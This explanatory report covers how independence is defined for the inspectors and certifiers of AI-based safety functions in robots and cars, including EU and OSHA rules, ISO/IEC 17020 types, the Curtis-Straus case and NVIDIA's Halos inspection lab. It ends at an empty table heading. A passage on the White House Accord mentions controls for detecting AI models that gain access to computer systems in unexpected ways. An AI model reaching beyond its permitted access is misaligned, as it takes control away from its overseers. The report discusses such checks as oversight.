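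The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, or Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, then changed when the rules for high-risk AI apply and how machinery is treated. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary from a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products. They had been due in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

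Machinery has moved to the part of the AI Act's product list that already contained cars, and most of the Act does not apply directly to products in that part. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. According to the annotated text in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these must reflect, among other things, the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery standards for AI exist, makers may use harmonised standards under the AI Act to show conformity.

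The omnibus did not postpone the duty to use a notified body, so notified bodies may have to assess learned safety functions for up to 18 months before the detailed AI requirements take effect. They will work from the Machinery Regulation's general provisions, which require a risk assessment covering the machine's whole life but contain no test for a neural network. Two notified bodies could therefore reasonably ask for quite different evidence.

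The omnibus also leaves the AI expertise of notified bodies less certain. The AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over do not include the Act's requirements for notified bodies. The Machinery Regulation has a general requirement of competence "in the specific field", so a notified body without machine-learning staff should still fail designation. But each member state's authority now has more room to decide what competence means.

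### Electrical approval in American workplaces

In the United States, the duty falls on the employer who runs the warehouse. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, generally requires employers to use electrical equipment approved by a *nationally recognized testing laboratory*. If no such laboratory handles a type of equipment, another public authority may inspect it, and for custom-built equipment the maker's own test data can be enough.

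The federal regulation *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, in the eCFR, sets the conditions for these laboratories. A laboratory must have the equipment, staff and written procedures for each type of product it approves. To the extent the product requires, it must also inspect factories and check in the field that makers use its mark properly. It must be "completely independent" of the makers and vendors of the equipment it tests, and of employers who must use approved equipment. OSHA reviews the application, usually visits the laboratory, and publishes a preliminary finding for at least 30 days of public comment. Recognition lasts five years and covers only the types of equipment named in OSHA's letter.

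These laboratories test electrical equipment against standards that mainly cover shock, fire and similar hazards. Some robot standards cover more, but a mark on a robot is evidence that its camera recognises a kneeling worker only if the standard includes a test for that.

A laboratory also cannot invent its own standard. The rule requires one that a standards organisation developed with input from industry, users and others, or one that OSHA has evaluated and found adequate. The international standard for balancing humanoid robots at work is still a draft.

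OSHA has no specific standard for robots, though employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards. From January 2027, a robot maker selling in both Europe and America may therefore need an outside assessor for the person detector in Europe, where it can assess electrical safety itself, and for electrical safety in America, where it can assess the person detector itself.

### The White House Accord

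The most recent American requirement for outside auditors covers the safety of AI models rather than robots or AI computers. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX set dates for carrying out the White House Accord, an AI safety agreement they had signed. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that each company will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026".

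The Accord's auditors will examine AI models and company controls, and nothing in the reported terms requires them to examine a processor, a safety manual or a robot. By the same date, the companies are to announce a process for controls that check whether models gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board should aim to meet by then to review compliance. NVIDIA could meet the deadline without changing how it assesses the safety of its robot computers.

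The Accord is also nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The published terms do not require the auditor to hold any accreditation, so the companies can choose someone with no experience of certifying safety-related products. Such an auditor may be suitable for an audit of company controls, but the report could not replace a product certificate.

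### Cars

American carmakers declare that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. This is usually called *self-certification*, although ISO and IEC call it a declaration. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys and tests samples, investigates defects and can order recalls, but it does not approve cars in advance. No federal rule requires an outside assessor for the AI computer that drives a car, so an outside assessment usually happens because the carmaker wants one or asks its supplier for one.

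The EU, Japan and many other countries require *type approval* for vehicles, under rules they agree at the United Nations. A government authority must approve each type of vehicle, or a system in it, before the maker can sell it. A *technical service*, an organisation the authority has designated to run tests and audits, does much of the examination. Countries that apply the same UN regulation accept each other's approvals. In Europe, a carmaker's own laboratory can act as the technical service for certain tests, under conditions set by law.

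UN Regulation 157 is an example of outside assessment for automation. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The maker submits a safety concept that describes how the system could fail or misjudge a situation and how the design deals with this. The assessor audits the concept, then tests the car on a track and on public roads. Germany's vehicle authority granted the country's first approval under the regulation to Mercedes-Benz in December 2021.

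The UN approval covers the vehicle type with that system installed, and there is no separate approval for the processor. A certificate for the chip can save the carmaker work, since the safety concept can refer to it, but the authority still has to assess the system in the car. This is better than the EU's item 6, under which the notified body assesses the learning system but doesn't have to assess the rest of the machine.

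### China

China requires certification for products in an official catalogue, including cars, and carmakers also need the industry ministry's permission to sell a model. Robots have had a separate mark, CR, since 2016. The mark is voluntary, as are the six humanoid robot standards that the market regulator approved in 2026. Buyers can still insist on the mark, and it can become a practical condition of sale if public tenders require it.

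The testing relies on a national centre for robot testing and assessment, based in Shanghai, with branches in other robot-making regions. Such a network can build experience quickly because it tests robots from many makers. Its weaknesses are that the same government also promotes the industry, and that a foreign buyer cannot assume a CR certificate meets European or American requirements.

### Who could do the work

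Large commercial testing groups are the obvious candidates. TÜV SÜD describes itself as the first notified body under the Machinery Regulation and says it can help with machine learning, among other technologies. TÜV Rheinland's *New Machinery Regulation* (2025) announced the company's designation in April 2025. DEKRA is also a notified body for machinery and a technical service for vehicles. UL Solutions is best known for its American product approvals, and the two TÜV companies and SGS also have recognised laboratories in the United States. All of them employ engineers who know functional safety, and most could draw on offices in several countries for a large project.

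It is less clear how many notified bodies can assess items 5 and 6, as neither the expert group's minutes of April 2026 nor the notified bodies' guidance of May 2026 gives a number. At least two companies are designated under the new Regulation, but a designation, like an accreditation, can be limited to certain categories. A maker has to check each body's scope in NANDO, the Commission's public database, before signing a contract.

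The notified bodies are organised around older kinds of product. Guidance from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery lists 13 specialist groups, for products such as woodworking machines, presses and refuse trucks, but no separate group for AI. DEKRA leads the woodworking group, TÜV Rheinland the one for plastics moulding and TÜV SÜD the one for lifting people. In 2025 the notified bodies set up a temporary working group on AI and considered giving the work to the existing group on safety components. That might be enough, since the safety components group already deals with sensors and control units, but it suggests that few notified bodies had specialist AI teams ready.

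Smaller specialists have more experience with electronics and software. *CertX and SGS join NVIDIA's robotics safety program* (2026), from the Swiss investment promotion agency GGBA, describes CertX as the first Swiss certifier accredited for functional safety and cybersecurity. CertX began in 2018 as a spin-off from an engineering school in Fribourg, and its staff have helped write standards for AI and automated systems. SGS bought it in December 2024. SGS's own work on processors includes SGS-TÜV Saar's certificate for the D45-SE core. SGS wants its annual revenue from digital assurance to be at least 200 million Swiss francs higher in 2027 than in 2023, according to Automotive World's *SGS strengthens Digital Trust capabilities through CertX collaboration with Nvidia*, so it has reason to hire.

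The American company exida is another specialist, accredited to certify the functional safety and cybersecurity of industrial equipment. It can judge a failure analysis or a software process, but its certificate does not replace the electrical approval that OSHA asks for. A robot maker would probably also have to arrange physical tests elsewhere. Like CertX, SGS, UL Solutions and the two TÜV companies, exida recognises NVIDIA's inspection lab as part of its certification process.

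Public bodies have less commercial interest in the result. INERIS, a French state institute for industrial risks, is a notified body and leads the European group on safety components. Germany's statutory accident insurers also run notified bodies. This arrangement is attractive because the insurers pay when a machine injures a worker. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology develops robot test methods but does not certify products. These bodies could provide reference tests and settle technical disputes. However, robots are a small part of their work, and with public budgets and salaries they struggle to compete for machine-learning engineers.

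None of these designations and accreditations shows that an assessor has examined a learned safety function in a real machine. Assessors have had few opportunities to do so. In April 2025 the standards bodies' representative told the European Commission's expert group that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. GGBA's account of CertX describes its accreditation and standards work but mentions no completed assessment of a humanoid. A robot maker choosing an assessor should ask for comparable cases and for the names and experience of the people who will do the assessment.

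Time on the test floor could run short even where the expertise exists. To show with 95% confidence that a person detector misses fewer than 1 approach in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 approaches without a miss. At one approach a minute, this takes 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, for a single version of the software. Simulation and recorded images can shorten the testing, but then somebody has to show that they represent real warehouses. Humanoids can also fall, so a laboratory testing them needs space, overhead lines to catch them and spare parts.

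More staff and bigger halls would not solve the problem of access to information. An assessor working for the robot maker can ask it for training images and test records. But the robot maker may never have seen the processor's circuit design or the raw results of its fault-injection tests, and the assessor has no contract with the chip vendor. The assessor can accept the vendor's certificate and safety manual as they stand, or try to negotiate access under a confidentiality agreement. A laboratory inside the vendor, such as NVIDIA's, can get the same data from colleagues.

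## When does an assessor count as independent?

The colleagues who supply that data work for a company that wants its customers' products to pass. Whether a lab inside such a company can count as independent depends on whose rules apply. Accreditation bodies use ISO/IEC 17020, which bases independence on an inspection body's ties to the kind of product it inspects. The functional safety standards base it on how separate the assessor is from the engineers who did the work, and they often allow an assessor from the same company. OSHA, the American workplace regulator, has focused on who owns the lab.

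### Types A, B and C

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, which accreditation bodies are now phasing out, sorts inspection bodies into three types.

Neither a *Type A* body nor its staff may design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects, and the body cannot belong to a company that does. A commercial lift inspector with no lift factory or maintenance business would qualify. A *Type B* body works only for the organisation it belongs to. A refinery might have a unit that inspects its pressure vessels, for example. The refinery owns and uses the vessels, but the inspectors may not operate or maintain them.

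A *Type C* body can belong to a company that designs or makes the items the body inspects, and it can also inspect for outside customers. The company has to keep inspection separate from its other work, and as a rule nobody may inspect an item they helped design or make.

ILAC reads "items" as the whole category named in the accreditation, such as pressure vessels, and not just the particular vessel being inspected. An engineer who designs mobile robots for one company therefore can't carry out Type A inspections of another company's mobile robots. ILAC also counts design advice as a conflicting activity, so a body that advises robot makers on their designs can't inspect robots as Type A. A body can have different types for different activities, such as Type A for lifts and Type C for robots, but only one type for each activity.

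### Conditions that risk controls cannot replace

An inspection body with a conflict of interest will usually offer safeguards, such as a code of conduct or a second reviewer. In its guidance, ILAC doesn't accept these as a substitute for the two core conditions of Type A, which are that the body must not take part in the business or belong to a company that does. Compliance with these conditions is "binary (yes or no)", so a body that fails either one has to end the situation or give up the classification. ILAC allows the body to rely on control measures only for links between separate companies, such as a common owner or a shared director.

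Ownership is a sensible test of independence because an accreditation body can find out fairly easily whether a lab and a factory belong to the same company. It is much harder to find out whether the factory's manager privately tried to influence an inspector.

ILAC also says that the requirements for impartiality and competence are the same for Types A and C. Inspection bodies of every type have to identify the risks to their impartiality and remove or reduce them. Type A status rules out only some of those risks. An inspector with no stake in robots can still be a friend of the robot maker's chief engineer, or depend on that company for most of the year's income.

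So a Type C body must be as honest as a Type A body, but an outsider can verify less about it. An outsider can use company records and contracts to confirm that a Type A body doesn't face certain pressures. A Type C body may well face them, so the outsider has to trust its internal controls and the accreditation body's periodic checks of those controls.

ILAC allows Type C because in some sectors most of the people who could inspect an item already work with it. If Type A were the only option, there might be nobody competent to accredit. This plausibly applies to AI computers, since the engineers who best understand a processor's failure modes tend to work for its vendor. But neither the standard nor ILAC's guidance requires an applicant to prove a shortage of outside experts, so a Type C accreditation is not evidence that an independent inspector was unavailable.

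### What the 2026 edition changed

The new edition keeps Type A and calls every other inspection body Type non-A. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a clause-by-clause comparison by the Australian accreditation body, summarises the conditions for Type A. A Type A body must be independent of the parties involved, and it must not have certain ties to any business that designs, makes, supplies, installs, buys, owns, uses or maintains "the items inspected or similar competitive items".

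| Tie | What Type A rules out | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Own activities | the body or its staff take part in the business | none |
| Legal entity | the body is part of a company in the business | none |
| Ownership | the body and a company in the business have a common owner | the owner has no ability to influence the outcome of an inspection |
| Boards | the common owner has appointees on both boards | their functions have no influence on the outcome |
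| Reporting lines | both report directly to the same higher management | this cannot influence the outcome |
| Contracts and other means | a company in the business can influence the outcome, for example through contractual control over the body | none |

The words "similar competitive items" are new. Under them, a lab owned by a robot maker cannot be Type A even if it inspects only rivals' robots. Such a lab has no reason to be lenient, but its owner would gain if a rival's robot failed or if the inspection revealed how the robot worked. ILAC had reached much the same result under the old edition by reading "items" broadly, so the change mostly turns guidance into a requirement.

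The wording applies less clearly to a company that sells a component. A computer does not compete with the robot that contains it, and the computer's vendor could say that it neither made nor sold the robot. But if the inspection covers how the robot maker integrated the computer, the computer is part of the item inspected, and the vendor supplied it. The vendor's engineers have probably also advised the robot maker on the design. An accreditation body should then refuse the vendor Type A status, although the vendor could argue otherwise.

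If the vendor moved its lab into a subsidiary, the ban on belonging to the same legal entity would no longer apply, but the conditions on ownership, boards and reporting lines still would. The vendor would have to show that, as sole owner, it could not influence the outcome of an inspection. That is difficult for an owner that can replace the lab's managers and set its budget.

The two requirements for Type non-A are much lighter. The company must provide safeguards that separate responsibility for inspection from its other activities, and nobody may inspect an item that they also design, make, supply, install or maintain. The second requirement mentions only "the same item", so an engineer who designed last year's robot could inspect a different model this year.

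Even the second condition has an exception. The rules of an inspection scheme may explicitly allow one person to do both jobs, provided this does not compromise the results. ILAC read the 2012 edition as requiring that permission to come from legislation or a regulator's published guidance. A private scheme owner can now grant it, so anyone relying on a non-A report should check whether the scheme allows this.

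The general duties still apply to non-A bodies, which must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise their impartiality and must not pay inspectors in a way that influences results. But a buyer learns less from the new label than from the old ones, because the refinery's in-house unit, formerly Type B, and a manufacturer's lab that inspects its customers' products, formerly Type C, are now both labeled non-A.

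Buyers will see both sets of labels for some time. The Irish accreditation board, INAB, already requires new applicants to use the 2026 edition, according to its *Transition Requirements for Inspection Bodies to ISO/IEC 17020:2026* (2026). From January 2027, existing bodies can apply to move to that edition. The transition assessment is optional for bodies whose annual visit falls in the first half of that year, and becomes part of the annual visit from July. INAB plans to make any remaining decisions in 2028 and will withdraw the accreditation of any body that has not completed the move before 30 March 2029.

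### How functional safety standards define independence

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, requires *confirmation measures*, which are checks on the development work by somebody who did not do it. The most important is the functional safety assessment, a judgement on whether the product achieves functional safety. The standard has four levels of independence for the person who carries out a check:

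| Level | Who may carry out the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | a different person from the one who did the work; the check itself is only a recommendation |
| I1 | a different person; the check is compulsory |
| I2 | a person from outside the team, who does not report to the same direct superior |
| I3 | a person independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

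The required level of independence for the functional safety assessment rises with the integrity level. ASIL A has no requirement, ASIL B requires I0, ASIL C requires I2 and ASIL D requires I3. The review of the hazard analysis requires I3 at every ASIL, presumably because any hazard the analysis misses will be missing from all later work.

Even at level I3, ISO 26262 does not require an assessor from another company. A chip maker's own safety department can assess an ASIL D processor if the department has its own management and budget, and if the manager responsible for releasing the chip has no authority over the department. An outside certificate for such a processor, like the one SGS-TÜV Saar issued for the D45-SE core, goes beyond what the standard requires.

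IEC 61508, the general standard, distinguishes between an independent person, department and organisation. An independent person is enough for a SIL 1 function. This is also enough for SIL 2 if the design is familiar, but a department is more appropriate if the design is complex or new, or if the company has little experience with similar designs. SIL 3 calls for a department or an organisation, depending on the same factors, and SIL 4 always requires an organisation. The warehouse robot's braking function reached SIL 2. If it relied on a new kind of AI computer, its assessor should come from an independent department at least.

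An "organisation" does not have to be a different company. A note in IEC 61508 explains that a company may be able to use an internal organisation whose management and other resources are separate from those of the developers. According to the same note, a small company with no second department has to hire an outsider.

These levels are well suited to catching mistakes. An engineer who has worked on a watchdog circuit for two years may no longer see a weakness that a colleague from another building would notice. The levels also give the assessor some protection from the project manager's deadlines. They offer much less protection against a shared commercial interest, since everyone in the company may lose a bonus if the product is late. The levels also cover only ties to the development work. A computer vendor's lab that assesses a robot maker's software qualifies as an independent organisation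 because it had no part in writing that software, even though the vendor has an interest in selling computers for the robot.

### OSHA's "completely independent" laboratories

OSHA requires a recognised laboratory to be "completely independent" of makers, vendors and employers. This sounds stricter than any of the requirements above, but the agency has changed how it interprets those words more than once.

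OSHA explained in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Clarification of the Types of Programs and Procedures* (1995) that a laboratory could use manufacturers' test data under certain controls. An organisation financially independent of the manufacturers still had to do the analysis and make the final decision.

A directive of 1999 then defined financial independence more sharply. OSHA presumed that a laboratory was under improper pressure if it had a "substantial relationship" with a manufacturer, vendor or major user of products that need approval. Four kinds of tie counted as one:

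- an organisational affiliation between them;
- a stake of more than 2% in the laboratory, held by such a company or by one of its major owners;
- significant financing from either of these;
- a person in a substantial position at the laboratory who had a significant financial interest in such a company, or was one of its directors or key staff.

The laboratory could rebut the presumption only with "clear and convincing evidence". If it failed, OSHA could still recognise it, but only under conditions the agency could monitor.

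### The Curtis-Straus case

Curtis-Straus, a testing laboratory in Massachusetts, applied to renew its recognition in June 2004. In May 2005 a subsidiary of the testing group Bureau Veritas bought it. Bureau Veritas belonged to Wendel, an investment company that was also a major owner of Legrand, a French maker of electrical products. Legrand owned no part of the laboratory, but the presumption applied because Wendel held far more than 2% of Curtis-Straus.

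Curtis-Straus replied that its link to Legrand was remote, that Wendel did not run its daily business, and that it had firewalls, including outside auditors and a compliance committee. It wrote that there was no reason to think directors would start "a complex international conspiracy" to compromise it. Meanwhile, Wendel cut its stake in Legrand from 32% to about 11%.

OSHA's *Curtis-Straus LLC; Application for Renewal of Recognition* (2011) announced a preliminary finding against renewal, at a time when Wendel owned 58% of the laboratory. OSHA argued that a majority owner has ultimate control even if it stays out of daily business, because it can change a subsidiary's policies, replace its leaders or sell it. Wendel's website described its approach to its investments as "hands-on". OSHA also objected that Wendel's chairman sat on the board of Bureau Veritas and that two executives of a Bureau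 Veritas subsidiary sat on the laboratory's board. The agency relied on the presumption of pressure and did not identify any test that had been distorted.

Wendel sold the last of its Legrand shares in June 2013, but it also had stakes in other manufacturers. According to OSHA's final decision, *Curtis-Straus LLC* (2014), Wendel owned 98.1% of a maker of industrial bakery equipment, 28.4% of an electronics company and 17.1% of Saint-Gobain, which sold solar equipment. It could also buy more manufacturers at any time. OSHA worried that Wendel might pressure the laboratory to approve its companies' products or to reject those of their competitors.

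What changed the outcome was an offer from the laboratory to pay for an outside monitor. OSHA renewed the recognition in April 2014, almost ten years after the application. It still found that Curtis-Straus was not free of commercial and financial pressure, but it considered the following conditions sufficient:

- A monitor approved by OSHA checks whether Wendel, or any company in which Wendel or an intermediate parent has a net stake above 2%, makes, sells or uses a product that the laboratory tests, or a component in it.
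- If a product fails, the monitor checks whether a Wendel company has a competing one.
- The monitor reports any such finding to OSHA within 10 days, and OSHA can then narrow or revoke the recognition.
- The laboratory and its immediate parent share no board members with Wendel, Bureau Veritas or other Wendel companies.
- The laboratory keeps all the firewalls it had described.

The stakes multiply along a chain of ownership. If Wendel owned half of a company that owned 10% of a switch maker, its net stake in the switch maker would be 5%, and the switches would count.

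In two decisions about laboratories with ties to manufacturers, OSHA seems to have given less weight to the size of the conflict of interest than to whether it could monitor it. In 2008 it refused to renew the recognition of Electro-Test, a laboratory owned by the manufacturer Emerson Electric. Electro-Test had a policy of not testing for Emerson companies, but Emerson made so many products, and bought and sold so many businesses, that OSHA saw no way to check that the policy was being followed. Intertek's parent had bought a small manufacturer with a single type of product, and OSHA accepted a promise that Intertek would not test that manufacturer's products.

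The Curtis-Straus arrangement appears to have lasted. *Bureau Veritas (formerly Curtis-Straus)*, the monitoring company Guidepost Solutions' own account, describes a separate review for each certification, including research into the product's critical components. In 2021, OSHA renewed the laboratory's recognition, by then under the Bureau Veritas name, and OSHA (2024) added seven test standards to its scope.

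These conditions would be useless for a lab that belongs to a computer vendor and inspects robots built on that vendor's computer. The monitor's task was to keep the owner's products and components out of the lab's work, but every robot this lab inspects contains the vendor's computer.

### A risk test since 2019

OSHA has since cancelled the directive with the 2% threshold and replaced it with *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (2019). The words "completely independent" remain in the regulation, but the 2019 document interprets them less strictly. A laboratory must identify the risks to its impartiality and eliminate or control them. Any remaining risks must be too small to undermine "the confidence of a reasonable person" in the laboratory's impartiality.

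This is close to the general impartiality rules in the ISO standards, and the directive requires laboratories to comply with ISO/IEC 17025 and ISO/IEC 17065. It helps large testing groups with complicated ownership, which no longer face a presumption that a 3% stake compromises their independence. But it also makes decisions less predictable, because two reasonable people could easily disagree about whether a firewall is good enough, but not about whether a shareholding is above 2%. The wording of the regulation has not changed, so OSHA could also return to a stricter reading without new legislation.

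### When a certifier may rely on another body's inspection report

An inspection body that is not independent can still contribute to an independent certificate. The certifier has to make the decision itself, but it can base it partly on inspections by others. European Accreditation's *Question 32.7 Other standards* (2016) explains that ISO/IEC 17065 even allows a certifier to use the laboratory of the company whose product it is certifying.

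According to that answer, the scheme owner decides which types of inspection body are acceptable. A certifier may always use a Type A body that meets the other requirements. For Types B and C, it has to analyse the conflict of interest and take steps to remove or reduce it. A Type B body should play no part in certifying its own parent company. The certifier has to tell its client before using a Type C body. European Accreditation expects certifiers to find it easier to show their independence with Type A bodies. The answer predates the 2026 edition, but the same logic should apply to non-A bodies, although the certifier must first find out what kind of non-A body it is dealing with.

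A robot maker may also present a report it obtained before applying for certification. The certifier must then take responsibility for the results and confirm that the inspection body was suitable.

OSHA requires its recognised laboratories to have their own qualified staff review each inspection report. The inspection body must not have subcontracted any part of the inspection. It must also meet ISO/IEC 17020. The laboratory must establish this through its own procedures and check it again every year, so an accreditation certificate alone is not enough. These requirements do not exclude Type C bodies.

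The 1995 notice, which OSHA rescinded in 2019, was stricter about test data from an organisation with a stake in the result. For a trial period, the laboratory had to witness the organisation's tests and repeat them in its own facility. After that, it had to visit every year and retest random samples. OSHA did not allow such data for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, partly because many of the tests for such equipment involve subjective analysis.

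A certifier should rely far more readily on a vendor lab's findings when it can easily check them. If the lab reports that a robot runs the chip's self-test at every start, the certifier can switch the robot on and check. But if the lab reports that the robot maker's analysis of possible failures is complete, the certifier would have to repeat much of that analysis to confirm it. Inspections of AI systems include many findings that are hard to check in this way.

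### One lab under all the rules

Suppose a company sells a safety computer for robots and runs an inspection lab as one of its departments. The lab checks whether robot makers have integrated the computer correctly. Its inspectors do no design work and give no advice. The head of the lab reports to a quality director who has no responsibility for sales or product development. For the OSHA rows, suppose also that the lab applies for recognition to approve such robots.

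| Rules | Does the lab qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17020:2012, Type A | no | the lab's own company supplies the computer in every robot it inspects |
| ISO/IEC 17020:2012, Type B | no | it inspects for other companies |
| ISO/IEC 17020:2012, Type C | yes | the company separates inspection from design, and different people do each |
| ISO/IEC 17020:2026, Type A | no | it is part of the company that supplies the computer, and no risk control can make up for that |
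| ISO/IEC 17020:2026, Type non-A | yes | the same separation is enough |
| ISO 26262, level I3 (if the customer makes cars) | yes | it is outside the customer's company; it could even assess its own company's computer if the developers had no power over it |
| IEC 61508, independent organisation | yes | its management and resources are separate from the robot maker's |
| OSHA's 1999 policy | no | a vendor owns all of it, and the threshold was 2% |
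| OSHA's 2019 directive | doubtful | it would have to satisfy a "reasonable person" although its owner profits when the robots sell |
| Use of its reports by an outside certifier | yes, with checks | the certifier must examine the conflict, verify the lab's competence and make its own decision |

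## What does NVIDIA's accredited inspection lab inspect, and for whom?

NVIDIA has run the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab since January 2025. Halos is NVIDIA's brand name for its safety hardware, software and services. The lab examines other companies' sensors, computer modules, cars and robots, and reports whether they use NVIDIA's platform as NVIDIA's safety documents require. The lab's customers build machines on NVIDIA's computers or sell parts that connect to them.

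### From cars to humanoids

ANAB, the American accreditation body, accredited the lab on 2 January 2025. The lab was originally called the DRIVE AI Systems Inspection Lab, after NVIDIA's DRIVE computers for cars, and its scope covered only vehicles. The first participants were the car supplier Continental and Sony's image sensor business. At the launch, NVIDIA said it expected to add robots and a testing component.

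ANAB first extended the lab's scope to robots on 6 June 2025, adding industrial and farm machines. ANAB (2025) listed the uses that NVIDIA could now target, including autonomous forklifts, humanoids and autonomous surgery.

On 22 June 2026 NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, which combines an industrial AI computer called IGX Thor with safety software and the lab's inspections. Agility was the first robot maker to sign up. According to NVIDIA (2026), Agility is building IGX Thor into the system that detects people near its humanoid Digit, and will also have the lab inspect Digit. ANSI, ANAB's parent organisation, issued a statement the same day titled *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026), although ANAB had accredited the lab almost 18 months before the statement and had added robots to the accreditation a year before the statement.

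### The scope, line by line

The first scope had seven lines. The version of June 2025 has eleven, and ANAB does not appear to have published a later one.

| What the lab inspects | NVIDIA documents it inspects against | Standards or regulations cited |
|---|---|---|
| Car hardware, functional safety | chip safety manual, requirements for integrators | ISO 26262 |
| Car software, functional safety | safety manuals for the operating system, software libraries and driving software; technical safety requirements | ISO 26262 |
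| Car hardware and software, safety of the intended functionality | technical safety requirements | ISO 21448 |
| Car hardware, cybersecurity | security guidelines, sensor protection profiles | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Car software, cybersecurity | cybersecurity manuals, sensor protection profiles | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| AI in safety functions | none | ISO/PAS 8800; TR 5469 for information |
| Vehicle regulations | none | annexes of six UN regulations, including Regulation 157 |
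| Industrial safety electronics | IGX application note | IEC 61508 |
| Machine controls | IGX application note | ISO 13849 |
| Controls of tractors and farm machines | IGX application note | ISO 25119 |
| Autonomous farm machines | IGX application note | ISO 18497 |

In nine of the eleven lines, the lab checks whether a product meets NVIDIA's own requirements. The scope describes these inspections as "based on" the standards in the right-hand column, but the column that defines the type of inspection names only NVIDIA's requirements. It therefore seems safer not to assume that a robot that passes under the machine-controls line also meets ISO 13849.

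The four lines for industrial and farm machines all depend on one application note about using IGX in safety-related systems. NVIDIA offers an application note on this subject only under a non-disclosure agreement. This is probably the same note, in which case the employer who runs the warehouse can find out that a robot passed inspection but not what the requirements were.

The two lines of inspection that use no NVIDIA documents are more open to outside scrutiny. For vehicle regulations, the lab checks a carmaker's documents against published UN text, although only a government authority can approve the car. The AI line also works well for cars because of ISO/PAS 8800, but it is much weaker for robots because TR 5469 contains no binding criteria for a robot's person detector.

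The lab's accredited scope does not include ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. ANAB's list of uses links humanoids only to IEC 61508, which has no requirements for keeping a two-legged machine upright. Both cybersecurity entries cover DRIVE, the car platform, but Agility and NVIDIA plan to use the lab to check Digit's cybersecurity protections as well as its software and AI. Unless ANAB has widened the scope since June 2025, the cybersecurity check would fall outside the accreditation.

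The certificate expires on 2 January 2027, and ANAB does not appear to have published a renewal as of early December 2026. One could easily come before then, but anyone who receives a lab report dated 2027 should check the current certificate and scope on ANAB's website.

### How an inspection works

According to the lab's own web page, NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, an inspection begins with a kickoff meeting at which the lab gives the customer detailed checklists. A series of audits follows, and each ends with a written list of open points. After the audits, the lab issues an inspection report and an inspection certificate, which the customer can take to an outside certifier.

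Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot has chosen IGX Thor. The chip contains a *safety island*, a small processor that is physically separate from the main processors and has its own power supply and clock. NVIDIA's software collects hardware errors from the whole chip and passes them to the safety island and to a separate safety microcontroller. If the robot maker never connects that microcontroller to the brakes, the robot can keep driving after the chip detects its own failure. An inspector who knows the platform should notice the missing connection in the design documents before anyone builds the robot.

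The accreditation covers document review only, but press reports have given a different impression. Quartz (2026) wrote that robot makers can "complete safety testing" in the lab, and Liu's *From the Lab to the Road* opens with engineers watching a prototype car on the lab's test track. The lab may well run tests, and NVIDIA did plan to add them, but the accreditation in its June 2025 form would not cover them. A certificate from the lab is therefore not evidence that anyone has physically tested the robot, for example by driving it at a dummy and measuring where it stopped.

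NVIDIA now has a separate framework for producing evidence about how cars perform, called Halos SAFE (Safety Assurance Framework for Evaluation). It announced the framework at its Berlin conference on 21 October 2026, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026). Halos SAFE links simulation, tests of software and hardware, road trials and monitoring of cars in service. Potter explains in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that developers use shared scenarios and performance targets, and that regulators should be able to trace each safety claim to particular tests.

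Simulation plays a large part in this because road tests alone would take too long. In a technical brief on its Safety Evaluation Framework, NVIDIA estimates that human driving causes one death in every 10⁶ to 10⁷ hours, depending on the region, and notes that a target for self-driving cars is often ten times stricter, or one death in 10⁷ to 10⁸ hours. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this target, a fleet would have to drive 3 × 10⁷ to 3 × 10⁸ hours without a death. A thousand cars running day and night would need roughly 3 to 34 years.

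Halos SAFE is not part of the lab's accredited work, and it applies only to vehicles. A humanoid gets the document review alone.

### What "Halos Certified" means

If a product passes inspection, NVIDIA calls it "Halos Certified". According to the lab's page, NVIDIA's experts have reviewed the product's design and supporting documents, the designation covers only the requirements inspected, and an outside agency's certification of the finished product "remains a separate assessment".

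This description is fair, but the name contradicts it. In ISO/IEC terms, certification is a statement made by a third party, and ANAB has accredited the lab only for inspection. "Halos inspected" would be accurate. A buyer who sees "certified" on a data sheet could reasonably think the robot has already been through the step that NVIDIA itself says is still to come.

The page also overstates the international recognition of the lab's findings. It describes ANAB as recognised in 80 countries, including China, and refers to "an international treaty" on mutual recognition. The agreement is between accreditation bodies, not governments, so it does not oblige a Chinese regulator or a German notified body to accept NVIDIA's findings about a robot.

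### Who belongs to the lab, and who recognises it

In June 2026 the lab had 43 members, of which 16 worked on vehicles, 23 on robots and four on both. They included robot makers such as Agility and Boston Dynamics, the forklift group KION, module makers such as Advantech, and many chip and sensor suppliers, among them Bosch, Infineon, Ouster and Texas Instruments. Members take part in the programme, but their products have not necessarily passed inspection.

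Members that make robots mainly want evidence for their final certification, while those that make sensors want to show customers that their sensors meet the requirements for use with NVIDIA's hardware and software. A sensor maker can therefore use the lab's certificate in sales even if no outside certifier reads it.

Six certifiers recognise the lab as part of their certification process, but they are not entirely separate from NVIDIA or from each other.

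| Certifier | Other ties named in the announcements |
|---|---|
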